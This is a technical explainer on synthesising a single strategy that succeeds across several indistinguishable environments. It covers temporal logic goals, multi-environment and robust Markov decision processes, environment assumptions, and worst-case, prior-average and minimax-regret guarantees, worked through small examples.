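# Synthesising one strategy that works in every environment an agent cannot tell apart

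## One strategy for several possible environments

In computer science, synthesis is the automatic construction of a program or plan from a description of what it must achieve. The designer usually also supplies a model of the world in which the program will run. In synthesis for multiple environments, the designer has several such models, does not know which is right, and cannot count on the program finding out. The task is to construct one strategy that achieves the goal in all of them, or to show that no such strategy exists.

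A small example shows most of the difficulty. An agent stands in a room with two doors and must go through one of them, once. In one possible room, the left door is safe and the right door opens onto a pit. In the other, the doors are swapped. The two rooms look the same to the agent. The rule "go left" works only in the first room, and "go right" works only in the second. No deterministic rule works in both rooms, because it receives the same input in each and so gives the same output.

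Now suppose the agent can first knock on the left door, which sounds hollow in the first room and dull in the second. The rule "knock, then go left after a hollow sound and right after a dull one" succeeds in both rooms. The first action must still be the same in both, but the second can differ because the agent has by then heard a different sound in each room.

### Environments, histories and strategies

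An *environment* is a model of how the world responds to the agent's actions. *Synthesizing Agent Protocols From LTL Specifications Against Multiple Partially-Observable Environments* (De Giacomo, Felli and Lomuscio, 2012) describes it as a finite machine with a set of states, an initial state, and a transition function that gives the next state for each state and action. An *observation* is what the agent sees of the current state, and different states may yield the same observation. The *environment set* contains all the candidate environments in which the strategy must work. One of them is the actual environment throughout the run. The candidates may have different states, but they must accept the same actions and have the same set of possible observations so that one strategy can run in all of them.

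The *observation history* is the sequence of the agent's observations so far. A *strategy* is a function σ that gives the next action for each observation history. It is also called a policy in reinforcement learning and a plan in planning. Some models also include the agent's past actions in the history. This adds nothing for a strategy without randomness, because the strategy and the past observations determine the past actions.

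Two environments are *indistinguishable* as long as they have produced the same observation history. *Synthesis from Knowledge-Based Specifications* (van der Meyden and Vardi, 2013) similarly defines two moments in different runs as indistinguishable if the agent's observations up to them form the same sequence. Since a strategy σ is a function of the observation history, the agent takes the same action σ(h) in every environment that has produced the history h, as in the example of the two doors.

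Once two histories differ, they remain different, so an environment that the agent has ruled out stays ruled out. The *knowledge set*, the set of environments still possible given the history, can therefore shrink but never grow. It may never shrink to one environment, because two environments may remain indistinguishable forever. The strategy then has to succeed in both without the agent learning which is the actual one.

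De Giacomo and colleagues give an example with three environments. Two are small grids in which a car has to cross a railway while a train shuttles along it. The third is a version of the Wumpus world, a textbook puzzle in which the agent must avoid a pit and a monster. All three produce the same first observation, so the strategy moves east in all three. At the next step the second grid produces a danger signal and the other two produce nothing. The strategy can then branch, moving east again in the second grid and waiting in the other two. An agent that reacted only to its current observation could not solve this problem, because it would have to move in the same direction every time it received the same signal, and the signal does not show where the train is.

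### Chance and belief

These environments are deterministic, meaning the same action in the same state always has the same result. In a *Markov decision process* (MDP), the agent sees the current state and picks an action, and each possible next state has a probability. In a *partially observable* MDP (POMDP), the agent receives only an observation of the new state, which may leave several states possible. It can keep a *belief*, a probability for each hidden state or environment, and update it by Bayes' rule after every observation.

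Suppose the knock is unreliable, so the left door sounds hollow with probability 0.8 in the first room and 0.2 in the second. If an agent starts with even odds, one hollow sound raises its belief in the first room to 0.8, because 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. A second hollow sound raises it to about 0.94. The knowledge set does not change, since both sounds are possible in both rooms.

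A *multi-environment MDP* is a finite set of MDPs with the same states and actions but different transition probabilities. The agent sees the state but not which MDP it is in. *An Introduction to Multi-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (Raskin, 2026) includes essentially the two-doors example, in which one action leads to the target in the first environment, another action leads there in the second, and every strategy without randomness wins in exactly one. If the designer also assigns a probability to each environment, the model becomes a POMDP whose hidden part never changes during the run. Most natural questions about general POMDPs are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers them correctly in every case. Many of these questions are decidable for multi-environment MDPs, which is the main reason for studying them separately.

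### Goals that extend over time

An agent that has to get out of a room reaches its goal once. A printer scheduler or a network controller has no end point, and its designer wants to specify goals like "always avoid X" or "visit A again and again". These are called temporal goals, and they concern the whole run, which the theory treats as infinite.

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced for specifying programs, is a language for such goals. Its formulas combine plain statements about the current moment with a few operators:

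- "next φ" holds if φ holds one step later.
- "φ until ψ" holds if ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that.
- "eventually φ" holds if φ holds now or at some later step.
- "always φ" holds if φ holds now and at every later step.

The operators can be nested. "Always eventually A" means that at every moment the run is in A or will visit A later, so it visits A infinitely often. "Eventually always A" means that from some moment on, the run stays in A. In the car and train example, the goal is "always eventually A, and always eventually B, and always not dead".

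Goals are written in LTL partly for precision and partly so that algorithms can work with them. An algorithm can translate an LTL formula into an automaton, a finite machine that reads a run and accepts it exactly when the goal holds, and synthesis methods then work on the automaton. Finkbeiner's *Synthesis of Reactive Systems* gives the example of an arbiter, a circuit that shares one resource between two clients. The arbiter must never grant both clients access at once, and it must eventually answer every request with a grant. LTL is limited under uncertainty because it cannot refer to what the agent knows. Van der Meyden and Vardi therefore add a knowledge operator, which can express rules such as "acknowledge the message as soon as you know it has arrived".

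### The order of the quantifiers

Two statements about an environment set are easy to confuse:

1. There is a strategy σ such that, for every environment E, σ achieves the goal in E.
2. For every environment E, there is a strategy σ that achieves the goal in E.

Statement 1 implies statement 2, because the same strategy works in each environment. The converse fails in the example of the two doors, where each room has a strategy that gets the agent out safely but no single strategy does so in both. Synthesis for multiple environments requires statement 1. Testing each candidate separately, with a solution made for it, establishes only statement 2.

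Hu and De Giacomo's *Generalized Planning* gives the example of a robot in a row of cells that has to move to cell B at the far end and stop there. Its only sensor reports whether it is at B. For a row of five cells, four moves to the right solve the problem, and every other length has its own solution of this kind. The plan "move right until you observe B" works for all lengths. Without the sensor, statement 2 remains true, but statement 1 becomes false as soon as two lengths are possible, because a plan without observations is a fixed list of moves, which ends at B for only one length.

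The robot never learns how long the row is. It doesn't need to identify the environment as long as the differences that matter for its next action become visible in time. In some problems, no difference matters. Finkbeiner points out that the arbiter can ignore all requests and alternate its grants between the two clients, and it will meet its specification whatever the clients do.

Sometimes an agent gets the information it needs too late. *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications* (Pnueli, 2006) gives an example of a specification that "requires clairvoyance" because the system's grants must match requests that have not yet come in. Each complete sequence of requests has a correct sequence of grants, but a system that must respond as the requests arrive cannot produce it.

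The agent may also never receive the information. Kupferman and Vardi, in *Synthesis with Incomplete Information*, describe a printer scheduler that sees when users send jobs but cannot see whether the paper in a job contains a bug. The new rule forbids printing a buggy paper from the first user. Since any job from that user might contain a bug, the scheduler can obey the rule only by printing none of them. If it must also print the user's sound papers, it faces the same problem as in the example of the two doors, because a sound paper and a buggy one give it the same history but require opposite actions.

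### How the problem developed

The oldest version of this problem is due to the logician Alonzo Church; Finkbeiner dates it to 1957 and Pnueli to 1965. Church asked whether, given a required relation between a circuit's inputs and outputs, some circuit satisfies it for all inputs, and how to construct one. Each infinite input sequence is treated as one environment. In 1969 Büchi and Landweber solved the problem by treating it as a game between the system and its environment, and Rabin solved it with automata that run on infinite trees. Both solutions started from a logic that takes an extreme amount of computation to translate into automata, and temporal logic later reduced that amount. The first syntheses from temporal logic, around 1981, required only that some run could satisfy the formula. As Pnueli remarks, the resulting programs were acceptable only if the environment cooperated fully.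 Pnueli and Rosner (1989) instead required a strategy that wins against every behaviour of the environment. The worst-case running time is doubly exponential, which by Pnueli's account discouraged further research for a long time.

Methods for synthesis with incomplete information already existed for LTL goals by 1997, when Kupferman and Vardi extended them to branching-time logics, which can also express that some future must remain possible. They showed that hidden inputs do not raise the worst-case complexity class. Hu and De Giacomo (2011) moved from one environment with hidden parts to a set of separate environments that need share only the agent's actions and observations. In their work the agent had to reach certain states; De Giacomo and colleagues extended the method to LTL goals a year later. In 2014 Raskin and Sankur added chance in *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes*.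 Their motivating case is a medical treatment for two populations of patients who respond differently, where the doctor cannot diagnose which population a patient belongs to. The doctor may adjust the therapy to the patient's response, but it has to work well for both populations.

### Trained agents

None of this work was about machine learning, but two problems with trained agents have the same structure. *Distribution shift* is a difference between training and deployment in the environments that occur or in how often they occur. For example, a delivery robot trained only on dry floors may have to work on wet ones. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent stays capable in new situations but acts as if pursuing a proxy goal, which rewards nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but not elsewhere. If every training maze has its exit in the top right corner, an agent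 may learn to head for that corner, and it will then go there efficiently even when the exit is somewhere else.

When the training data fit several environments, or the rewards fit several goals, the agent must act the same way under all candidates that agree on everything it has observed. The formal models need little change to cover uncertain goals, because Hu and De Giacomo already give each environment its own goal. Two copies of one maze with different goals are then two environments that the agent cannot tell apart unless a reward or a correction after training separates them. The larger difference is that synthesis starts from an explicit set of environments, whereas the designer of a trained agent has no complete list of the environments and goals that training left open.

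### Complexity classes

The difficulty of a synthesis problem is often expressed as a complexity class, which describes how the time or memory an algorithm needs in the worst case grows with the size n of its input.

| Class | Problems it contains |
|---|---|
| P | An algorithm solves them in polynomial time, e.g. in proportion to n² or n³ |
| NP | An algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, though finding one may take much longer |
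| PSPACE | An algorithm solves them with a polynomial amount of memory, with no limit on time |
| EXPTIME | An algorithm solves them in exponential time, e.g. 2ⁿ steps |
| EXPSPACE | An algorithm solves them with an exponential amount of memory |
| 2EXPTIME | An algorithm solves them in doubly exponential time, e.g. 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps |

Each class contains all the classes above it in the table. A problem is *hard* for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. The steps between classes can be very large. For n = 10, n² is 100, 2ⁿ is 1,024, and 2 to the power 2ⁿ has 309 digits.

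The size of the input depends on how the designer writes it down. Twenty yes-or-no facts can describe more than a million states, so an algorithm that is fast relative to a list of states can be very slow relative to the short description. For instance, Hu and De Giacomo's planning problem is PSPACE-complete if the input lists the states and EXPSPACE-complete if it describes them compactly.

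## Describing the environments, the observations and the goal

The way a designer describes a practical problem affects the size of the synthesis problem and can determine whether a good strategy exists. Whether one exists depends mostly on which environments the designer includes in the set, whether the actual environment can change during the run, what the agent observes, and what counts as success.

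### Lists and ranges

The simplest environment set is a finite list. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, use the example of a team that protects an endangered bird from feral cats. The bird population is low, middle or high, and at every step the team either controls the cats or does nothing. Three experts agree about what happens if the team does nothing, but they disagree about other probabilities:

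| Probability | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A low population grows if the team controls the cats | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| A middle population grows if the team controls the cats | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.4 |
| A middle population looks low to the team | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Each expert's opinion becomes one environment. The team wants a plan that does well whichever expert is right, and doesn't have to say how much it trusts each one.

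Raskin lists other uses. The designer of a recommender system can group customers by age, gender and past choices, and model each group's behaviour as one environment. A robot may have to reach a goal in a maze when the layout, or the chance that a movement fails, is one of several known possibilities.

A list of environments gets long when several quantities are unknown, because each combination of values is a separate environment. Five unknown quantities with ten possible values each give 100,000 environments. Robohub's *Learning robust controllers that work across many partially observable environments* (2025) describes a method that handles even larger sets. Its main example is a robot that must get round a rock without knowing where the rock is, so each possible position is a separate environment.

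When a designer estimates probabilities from data, the estimates have margins of error, so the environment set can be a range instead of a list, such as all MDPs in which a certain probability lies between 0.1 and 0.9. A range describes infinitely many environments briefly, but the designer must decide whether the unknown probabilities vary independently. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) gives several versions of a model with three unknown probabilities. In one, each can independently take any value from 0.1 to 0.9, so the values 0.3, 0.1 and 0.8 are possible. In another, the second must be twice the first, which rules those values out. In the strictest, the third must also equal the first, so the first determines the other two.

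Links of this kind arise whenever one cause affects many probabilities. Suilen and colleagues mention a drone in uncertain weather, which determines all the unknown probabilities together. A separate interval for each probability would allow combinations that no weather produces.

### Logical assumptions

A designer can also describe the environments by a rule they all obey. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2018) represents each environment as a strategy, a function that maps each sequence of agent actions to the environment's next state. An *environment assumption* is any non-empty set Ω of such environment strategies. An agent strategy σ achieves a goal assuming Ω if the run that σ produces with each environment strategy in Ω satisfies the goal.

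In practice the designer writes the assumption as a temporal formula, such as "always, if the robot is in room 1 and moves, it is in room 1 or room 4 at the next step". The set Ω then contains every environment strategy that makes the formula true whatever the agent does. Another common assumption is fairness, which means that if the agent takes the same action in the same state infinitely often, each possible result follows infinitely often. The agent can then rely on retrying an action that sometimes fails.

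If Ω were empty, every agent strategy would count as a solution for every goal, because there would be no environment in which it could fail. A formula can therefore serve as an assumption only if some environment strategy can guarantee it. For example, "the agent will eventually press the button" cannot be an assumption, because no environment can make the agent press it.

This condition prevents a strategy from succeeding merely by making the assumption false. Designers often ask for a strategy that satisfies "the assumption implies the goal", and this formula is also true when the assumption is false. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares such a strategy to a coach who promises to win a match provided that no player gets injured, and who can keep the promise either by winning or by injuring a player.

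In their technical example, a system must grant every request at the next step, assuming that requests keep coming and that no client repeats a request before receiving a grant. A system that never grants anything satisfies the implication from the assumption to the goal, because it makes the assumption fail. After one request, the client must either wait forever, so that requests stop coming, or break the rule against repeating. Under the definition of Aminof and colleagues, the formula is not a valid assumption, since no environment can guarantee it against a system that never grants.

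A designer can test a formula by swapping the roles and checking whether the environment has a winning strategy. Bloem and colleagues consider this requirement rather strong. It excludes assumptions that hold only if the system cooperates, which a designer may need when the environment consists of other components that wait for the system's replies.

Even for a valid assumption, the implication is a stricter requirement than the definition. Suppose the environment first turns a light on or leaves it off, and the agent then either presses a button or doesn't. The assumption is "if the light is on, the agent presses", and the goal is "if the light is on, the agent does not press". An environment can guarantee the assumption only by leaving the light off, because the agent might not press. The goal holds whenever the light is off, so every agent strategy achieves it under the assumption. But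 an agent that always presses violates the implication in a run where the light is on.

Aminof and colleagues prove that a designer can still use the implication to find a solution. Every strategy that guarantees the implication also achieves the goal under the assumption, and if any strategy achieves the goal under the assumption, then some strategy guarantees the implication. Their proof uses the fact that one side always has a winning strategy in these games. If no agent strategy guarantees the implication, then some environment strategy guarantees that the assumption holds and the goal fails. That environment strategy belongs to Ω, so no agent strategy can achieve the goal under the assumption.

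### A fixed unknown or a changing one

*Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates *static* and *dynamic* uncertainty with a drone that drifts. The uncertainty is static if a dented blade causes the drift, because the probability is unknown but constant, and dynamic if wind causes it, because the probability changes with the wind. The paper also describes a case in between, in which a municipality tries out different positions for its drone monitors and later leaves them in place, so the chance of detection varies for a while and then becomes constant.

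In a multi-environment MDP, the environment is unknown but does not change during a run. A *robust MDP* has a set of possible probability distributions for each state and action, and a strategy's value is the worst result an imaginary adversary can cause by choosing from these sets. In the dynamic version, the adversary chooses again at every step.

Raskin shows why this matters with an example of two environments, A and B. In state 1, the agent can take action c, which keeps it there with probability 2/3 in A and 1/3 in B, and otherwise moves it to state 2. From state 2, it can go back to state 1 or make a final choice between actions a and b. Action a leads to the target in A and to a dead end in B, and action b does the opposite.

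If the environment is fixed, the agent can repeat c in state 1 and count how often it stays and how often it moves. It guesses A if it stayed more often, and B otherwise. The guess is wrong with a probability of about 21% after 5 trials, 12% after 11, and less than 0.1% after 101. With enough trials, the probability of success gets as close to 1 as the designer likes.

Now suppose an adversary chooses between A and B again at every step. The count no longer helps, because the adversary's earlier choices don't restrict its choice when the agent finally takes a or b. If the adversary sees the agent's action before choosing, it can send the agent to the dead end every time. If it must choose first, the agent can succeed with probability 1/2 by picking a or b at random, and no number of trials can improve that probability.

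The designer therefore has to decide whether the adversary sees the agent's action before making its own choice. In an example by Suilen and colleagues, the agent can guarantee an expected reward of 55 if the adversary sees the action first and 75 if it does not. In another example, by Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, the values are 30 and 150.

The timing of the choice, which Raskin gives as the difference between the two models, is only part of the explanation. An environment set is *rectangular* if the possible probabilities for one state and action do not depend on those for any other. As Suilen and colleagues report, Iyengar proved in 2005 that static and dynamic uncertainty give the same worst-case reward for rectangular sets when the agent sees the state. The agent then has a best strategy that uses no memory, so an adversary gains nothing by later changing its most harmful choice for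 a state and action.

In the example, a rectangular set that contains A and B must also contain an environment in which both a and b lead to the dead end. The agent fails there even though the environment never changes. With only A and B in the set, the agent succeeds because the behaviour of c is linked to which final action is right. Keeping such links makes the guaranteed reward less pessimistic but the problem harder to solve, according to *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026).

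When part of the state is hidden, the agent generally needs memory, and the best guaranteed reward can depend on whether the unknown is fixed (static uncertainty) or can change (dynamic uncertainty), even for rectangular sets. In a small example by Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, it is 66⅔ for a fixed unknown and 65½ for a changing one. A designer who is unsure which case applies can assume that the unknown changes. The resulting guarantee also holds if the unknown is fixed, though it may be lower than necessary. Assuming that the unknown is fixed when it actually changes can produce a false guarantee.

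### What the agent observes

The actions and observations common to all the environments form their shared interface, which the designer sometimes has to create. Suppose that a door has a handle in only one of the environments. If the action "turn the handle" existed only there, the agent could tell which environment it was in from its list of available actions, although a real robot might have to try the door to find out. The designer can avoid this by adding the action to the other environments, where it has no effect. Suilen and colleagues define a multi-environment MDP so that an action available in a state in one environment must be available in that state in all of them.

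The sensor determines which strategies exist. One sensor is coarser than another if it gives the same reading for some states that the other distinguishes. Every strategy for the coarse sensor also works with the fine one, since the agent can ignore the extra detail. A strategy for the fine sensor may not work with the coarse one, because histories that differ under the fine sensor may look identical under the coarse one.

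In the bird example, the population has three levels but the team sees only "low" or "high". Over two decisions there are 2 + 4 = 6 observation histories, and with two actions available after each, there are 2⁶ = 64 strategies without randomness. If the team could see all three levels, there would be 3 + 9 = 12 histories and 4,096 strategies. Having more strategies to choose from can't make the best result worse, but it may not improve it. The robot in the row of cells, for example, needed only the sensor that detected the far end.

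The sensor may also be uncertain. Experts 1 and 3 agree about the cats and disagree only about how often a middle population looks low. Bovy, Probine and colleagues prove that a designer can convert disagreement about how the world changes into disagreement about what the agent sees, without changing how well any strategy performs. The converted model keeps a separate copy of the state for each environment, so the number of combined states grows exponentially with the number of environments. With three population levels, two experts give 9 combined states and ten experts give 59,049.

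### What counts as success

A designer can state the goal in terms of what the agent observes or in terms of the true state. If the goal concerns observations, the agent can always tell whether it is meeting the goal, but it may do so without achieving what the designer wanted. If the bird team's goal were to see "high", a population stuck at the middle level would meet it half the time, according to experts 1 and 2. Bovy, Probine and colleagues base the reward on the true level. When the population is high, the team earns 10 per step if it does nothing and 5 if it pays for cat control. When the population is low, these rewards fall to 0 and −5.

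When the goal concerns the true state, the agent can achieve it without knowing that it has. A robot that takes a route avoiding every possible position of the rock is safe even if it never learns where the rock was. If the robot in the row of cells only had to pass through cell B, and extra moves did no harm, a long enough series of moves to the right would work for every length up to some limit, without any sensor. The original task was harder because the robot had to stop at B, so it had to know that it had arrived.

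Each environment may also have its own goal or rewards. A worst-case guarantee requires comparing results across environments, so the rewards must be on the same scale. Bovy, Probine and colleagues warn that if one expert uses larger numbers than the others, the choice of units can bias the strategy.

### Too few environments or too many

A strategy that works in every environment in a set also works in any subset, but it may fail in environments outside the set. Adding environments therefore strengthens the guarantee but makes a solution harder to find.

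If the set of environments is too small, the guarantee can fail in the real world. Bloem and colleagues describe a flight control system whose specification assumes that fewer than 100 planes arrive at the same time. When the 101st plane arrives, the system might stop serving planes altogether and would still satisfy its specification, which requires nothing once the assumption is false.

Much smaller errors can matter too. Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* that the best strategy for one POMDP may do badly in a slightly different one. Bovy, Probine and colleagues measured the effect in a standard test problem where a robot must collect good rocks and avoid bad ones. A strategy computed for all the candidate environments guaranteed almost as much reward as the robot could expect if it knew which environment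 it was in. It did far better than a strategy computed for the wrong environment alone.

If the set of environments is too large, there may be no strategy that works in all of them. In the example of the two doors, knocking first gets the agent out of both rooms. If we add a third room in which both doors open onto a pit, no strategy works in all three, although knocking first still works in the original two. A designer can make this mistake without noticing, for example by replacing environments A and B with an independent range for each probability. This adds the environment in which both final actions fail, so the success probability that the agent can guarantee falls from nearly 1 to 0.

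A designer who knows how likely each environment is can leave out the rarest. Suilen and colleagues give the example of requiring a strategy to work in environments that together have at least 99% of the probability. For the drone, historical weather data could supply the probabilities. An exceptional storm would then no longer rule out every strategy, but the guarantee would not cover flights in that storm.

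## Choosing what to guarantee

When an environment involves chance, the designer has to decide what it means for a strategy to work there. The designer could require success on every possible run, success with probability 1, or success most of the time. If the strategy does better in some environments than in others, the designer also needs a way to combine the results.

### Definitions

Let P(σ, E) be the probability that strategy σ achieves the goal in environment E. If the goal is to earn reward, let V(σ, E) be the expected reward of σ in E, and let V*(E) be the highest expected reward that a strategy made for E alone could obtain. A prior b gives each environment E a probability b(E), and these probabilities sum to 1.

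| Guarantee | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Sure success | In every E, every possible run of σ achieves the goal |
| Almost-sure success | P(σ, E) = 1 for every E |
| Limit-sure success | For every ε > 0, some strategy σ has P(σ, E) ≥ 1 − ε for every E |
| Probability threshold λ | P(σ, E) ≥ λ for every E |
| Prior average of at least λ | The sum of b(E) × P(σ, E) over all E is at least λ |
| Regret of at most r | V*(E) − V(σ, E) ≤ r for every E |

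The *worst-case value* of an environment set is sup_σ min_E P(σ, E), the highest threshold that strategies can reach or approach arbitrarily closely. Limit-sure success means this value is 1. The *prior value* is the supremum of the prior average over all strategies. Raskin and Sankur also allow a separate threshold for each environment, so a doctor could ask for a therapy that works for 90% of one population and 70% of the other.

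*The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) explains the first three guarantees with two card games. In one, someone has removed a card from a deck of 52, and the player has to name it. The player may look at the top card and reshuffle as often as they like, but can guess only once. If they wait until they have seen 51 different cards, which takes about 230 draws on average, they can name the missing one. This strategy succeeds almost surely but not surely, because the same card could come up forever, although the probability of that is 0.

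In the other game, someone has added a second copy of one card, and the player has to name that card. No draw rules out any card. The player can only count how often each card appears, and after any number of draws, a wrong card may have been drawn most often. With more draws, the probability of success gets closer to 1 but never reaches it, so success is limit-sure but not almost sure.

For goals of the form "never do X", sure and almost-sure success are the same. A run that does X does so after finitely many steps, and any finite sequence of possible steps has a positive probability.

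### Three small examples

Raskin uses three examples with two environments, A and B, to show what a strategy may need. One is the two-doors problem without the knock, where every *pure* (non-random) strategy has a worst-case value of 0. If the left door is safe in A, an agent that takes it with probability p succeeds with probability p in A and 1 − p in B. Choosing by a fair coin therefore guarantees success with probability 1/2. No strategy can guarantee more, because the two probabilities add up to 1.

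In another example, the agent can gather evidence, but only for a random length of time. Each time it acts in state s, it stays there, makes a detour through state t and returns, or moves to state u. In u it must choose between two final actions, one right in A and the other right in B. Suppose the probabilities of staying, detouring and moving to u are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in A, and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 in B. The best rule is to choose the action for A if the agent has stayed more often than it has detoured, choose the action for B if it has detoured more often, and toss a coin if the counts are equal. This rule succeeds with a probability of about 0.66 in both environments. The probability is 0.6 for an agent that remembers only whether it last stayed or detoured, and 0.5 for one that ignores the evidence.

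Raskin and Sankur prove that no finite memory is enough for the best result in this example. Suppose the agent has m memory states. The list 0, 2, 4, ..., 2m has m + 1 numbers, so it must contain two numbers, i and a larger j, such that the agent is in the same memory state after i stays as after j stays. If i + 1 detours and then the move to u follow, the agent takes the same final action in both cases, although detours outnumber stays in the first case and stays outnumber detours in the second. In at least one case, it therefore takes the action less likely to succeed. A larger memory makes such mistakes rarer, and finite-state strategies can come arbitrarily close to 0.66.

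In the remaining example, the agent decides when to stop gathering evidence. The example with action c in the previous section has the same structure. The worst-case value is 1, but no strategy attains it. An agent that never makes its final choice never reaches the target, and one that does may have seen a misleading sample. The designer therefore has to pick an acceptable failure rate, such as 1%, before asking for a strategy.

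### A deck with a duplicated card

In *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*, Bordais and Raskin (2026) reduce the duplicate-card game to a deck of three cards. In environment 1, the deck has two copies of card 1 and one of card 2, so a draw shows card 1 with probability 2/3. In environment 2, the counts are reversed. The player draws as often as they like, returning each card to the deck, and then names the duplicated card.

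Suppose the player starts with the belief (1/4, 3/4), so that environment 2 seems three times as likely as environment 1. If the first draw shows card 2, Bayes' rule gives environment 2 a probability of

(3/4 × 2/3) / (1/4 × 1/3 + 3/4 × 2/3) = 6/7,

and the new belief is (1/7, 6/7). If the first draw shows card 1, the belief becomes (2/5, 3/5), and the player still thinks that card 2 is probably the duplicate. The calculation is easier with odds. Every card 1 doubles the odds of environment 1 and every card 2 halves them, so the odds of 1 to 3 become 2 to 3 after one card 1 and 4 to 3 after two.

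A player who wants to guarantee success in both environments cannot rely on a prior, but can draw n cards and name the one they saw more often. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of n independent results between 0 and 1 falls below its expected value by t or more with a probability of at most exp(−2nt²). The duplicated card makes up 2/3 of the draws on average, and the player can go wrong only if its share falls to 1/2 or less, which is a shortfall of at least 1/6. Setting t = 1/6 shows that the probability of error is at most exp(−n/18) in either environment.

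The inequality guarantees an error of at most 1% when n ≥ 18 × ln 100 ≈ 82.9, so 83 draws suffice. For an error of at most one in a million, 249 draws suffice. Each further tenfold reduction in the error adds about 41 draws. The inequality overestimates the number needed, and an exact calculation shows that 47 draws are enough for 1%.

The player can save more draws by using the results so far to decide when to stop. If they draw until one card leads by seven, the probability of error is 1/129, or about 0.8%, and the game takes 21 draws on average. But there is no fixed limit on how long the game may take.

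### How the worst case and the average are related

Bordais and Raskin prove two theorems that connect worst-case guarantees with averages over a prior. Both hold for parity objectives, a standard form into which algorithms can translate every LTL goal.

The first theorem assumes that the prior gives every environment a positive probability. A strategy then succeeds with probability 1 in every environment exactly when its average success probability under the prior is 1, because failure in any environment would bring the average below 1. Likewise, the worst-case value is 1 exactly when the prior value is 1. If the least likely environment has probability d, a failure rate of f in any environment adds at least d × f to the average failure rate. Keeping the average failure rate below d × ε is therefore enough to keep the failure rate below ε in every environment.

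If one environment has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, a strategy that always fails there can still succeed 99.9% of the time on average. The average must reach 99.999% to guarantee at least 99% success in that environment.

For success probabilities below 1, the two criteria can favour different strategies. Suppose the player in the three-card game has to guess after a single draw. With the prior (1/4, 3/4), the player gets the best average success probability, 3/4, by ignoring the draw and always naming card 2, but this always fails in environment 1. Naming the drawn card succeeds with probability 2/3 in both environments.

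By the second theorem, the worst-case value equals the lowest prior value over all priors. In the one-draw game, let b be the probability of environment 1. The player can always name card 1, always name card 2, or name the card they drew, and the average results are b, 1 − b and 2/3 respectively. The prior value is the largest of these three numbers. Its minimum is 2/3, reached for any b from 1/3 to 2/3, and this is also the worst-case value.

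A strategy's average is never below its result in its worst environment, so no prior value can be below the worst-case value. The rest of the proof uses von Neumann's minimax theorem from game theory. In the game, a designer chooses a strategy and an opponent chooses an environment, and both may choose at random. The opponent's random choice is then a prior. If the designer announces a choice first, the opponent answers with the worst environment, and the result is the worst-case value. If the opponent announces a prior first, the designer answers with the best strategy for it, so the opponent picks the prior with the lowest value. By the minimax theorem, the order doesn't change the result when there are finitely many environments, as there are here, so the lowest prior value equals the worst-case value.

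In the game, the designer can pick one of several strategies at random before the run starts. Bordais and Raskin show that a single strategy that makes random choices during the run can produce the same probabilities as this initial pick in every environment, which completes the proof. Algorithms that approximate the worst-case value use this theorem.

The theorem allows a strategy with the best average at the lowest prior to do badly in the worst case. At even odds in the two-doors problem, "always go left" has the best possible average, 1/2, but a worst-case value of 0.

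The result also depends on randomness. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give an example with three options and three scenarios in which the numbers are costs:

| Option | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| y | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| z | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Option x has the smallest worst-case cost, but for every prior, either y or z has a lower expected cost. If the planner is allowed to choose between y and z by tossing a coin, its expected costs in the three scenarios are 2.5, 2.5 and 1, all lower than x's.

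### Worst-case value or regret

So far the worst case has meant the lowest probability of success. A designer can instead look at regret, which compares a strategy in each environment with the best strategy for that environment. The difference matters when one environment is nearly hopeless, as in a payoff table from Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*:

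| Strategy | Reward in environment 1 | Reward in environment 2 | Lowest reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Bold | 100 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

A designer who maximises the lowest reward chooses the cautious strategy, which avoids a loss of 1 in environment 2 but gives up a gain of 100 in environment 1. A designer who minimises the largest regret chooses the bold strategy. The cautious strategy has the higher average reward only if environment 2 has a probability above 100/101.

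The worst-case value is useless as a guide when one of the possible environments is hopeless. In the third room from the previous section, both doors open onto a pit, so every strategy has a worst-case value of 0, and an agent that knocks and listens scores no better than one that walks blindly through a door. *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (2025) reports that such ties are common when planners choose medical or social treatments from data. Regret avoids this tie because every strategy has a regret of 0 in the third room, where none could have done better. The agent that knocks has no regret in any of the three rooms.

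Dennis and colleagues prove a more general version. Suppose that every reward counts as a success or a failure, that the gap between the two groups is larger than any difference within either group, and that some strategy succeeds in every environment where success is possible. Then every strategy that minimises the largest regret also succeeds in all of those environments. This is because failing where success was possible gives a regret at least as large as the gap, while the strategy that succeeds whenever possible always has a regret smaller than the gap.

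*Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) describes minimax regret as less conservative than the worst-case value. Anderson and Zachary tested both on random problems with three options, two equally likely scenarios and costs between 0 and 1. Minimising the worst-case cost gave an average cost of 0.343, and minimising regret gave 0.329. Minimising the average cost, which requires knowing that the scenarios are equally likely, would have given 0.325.

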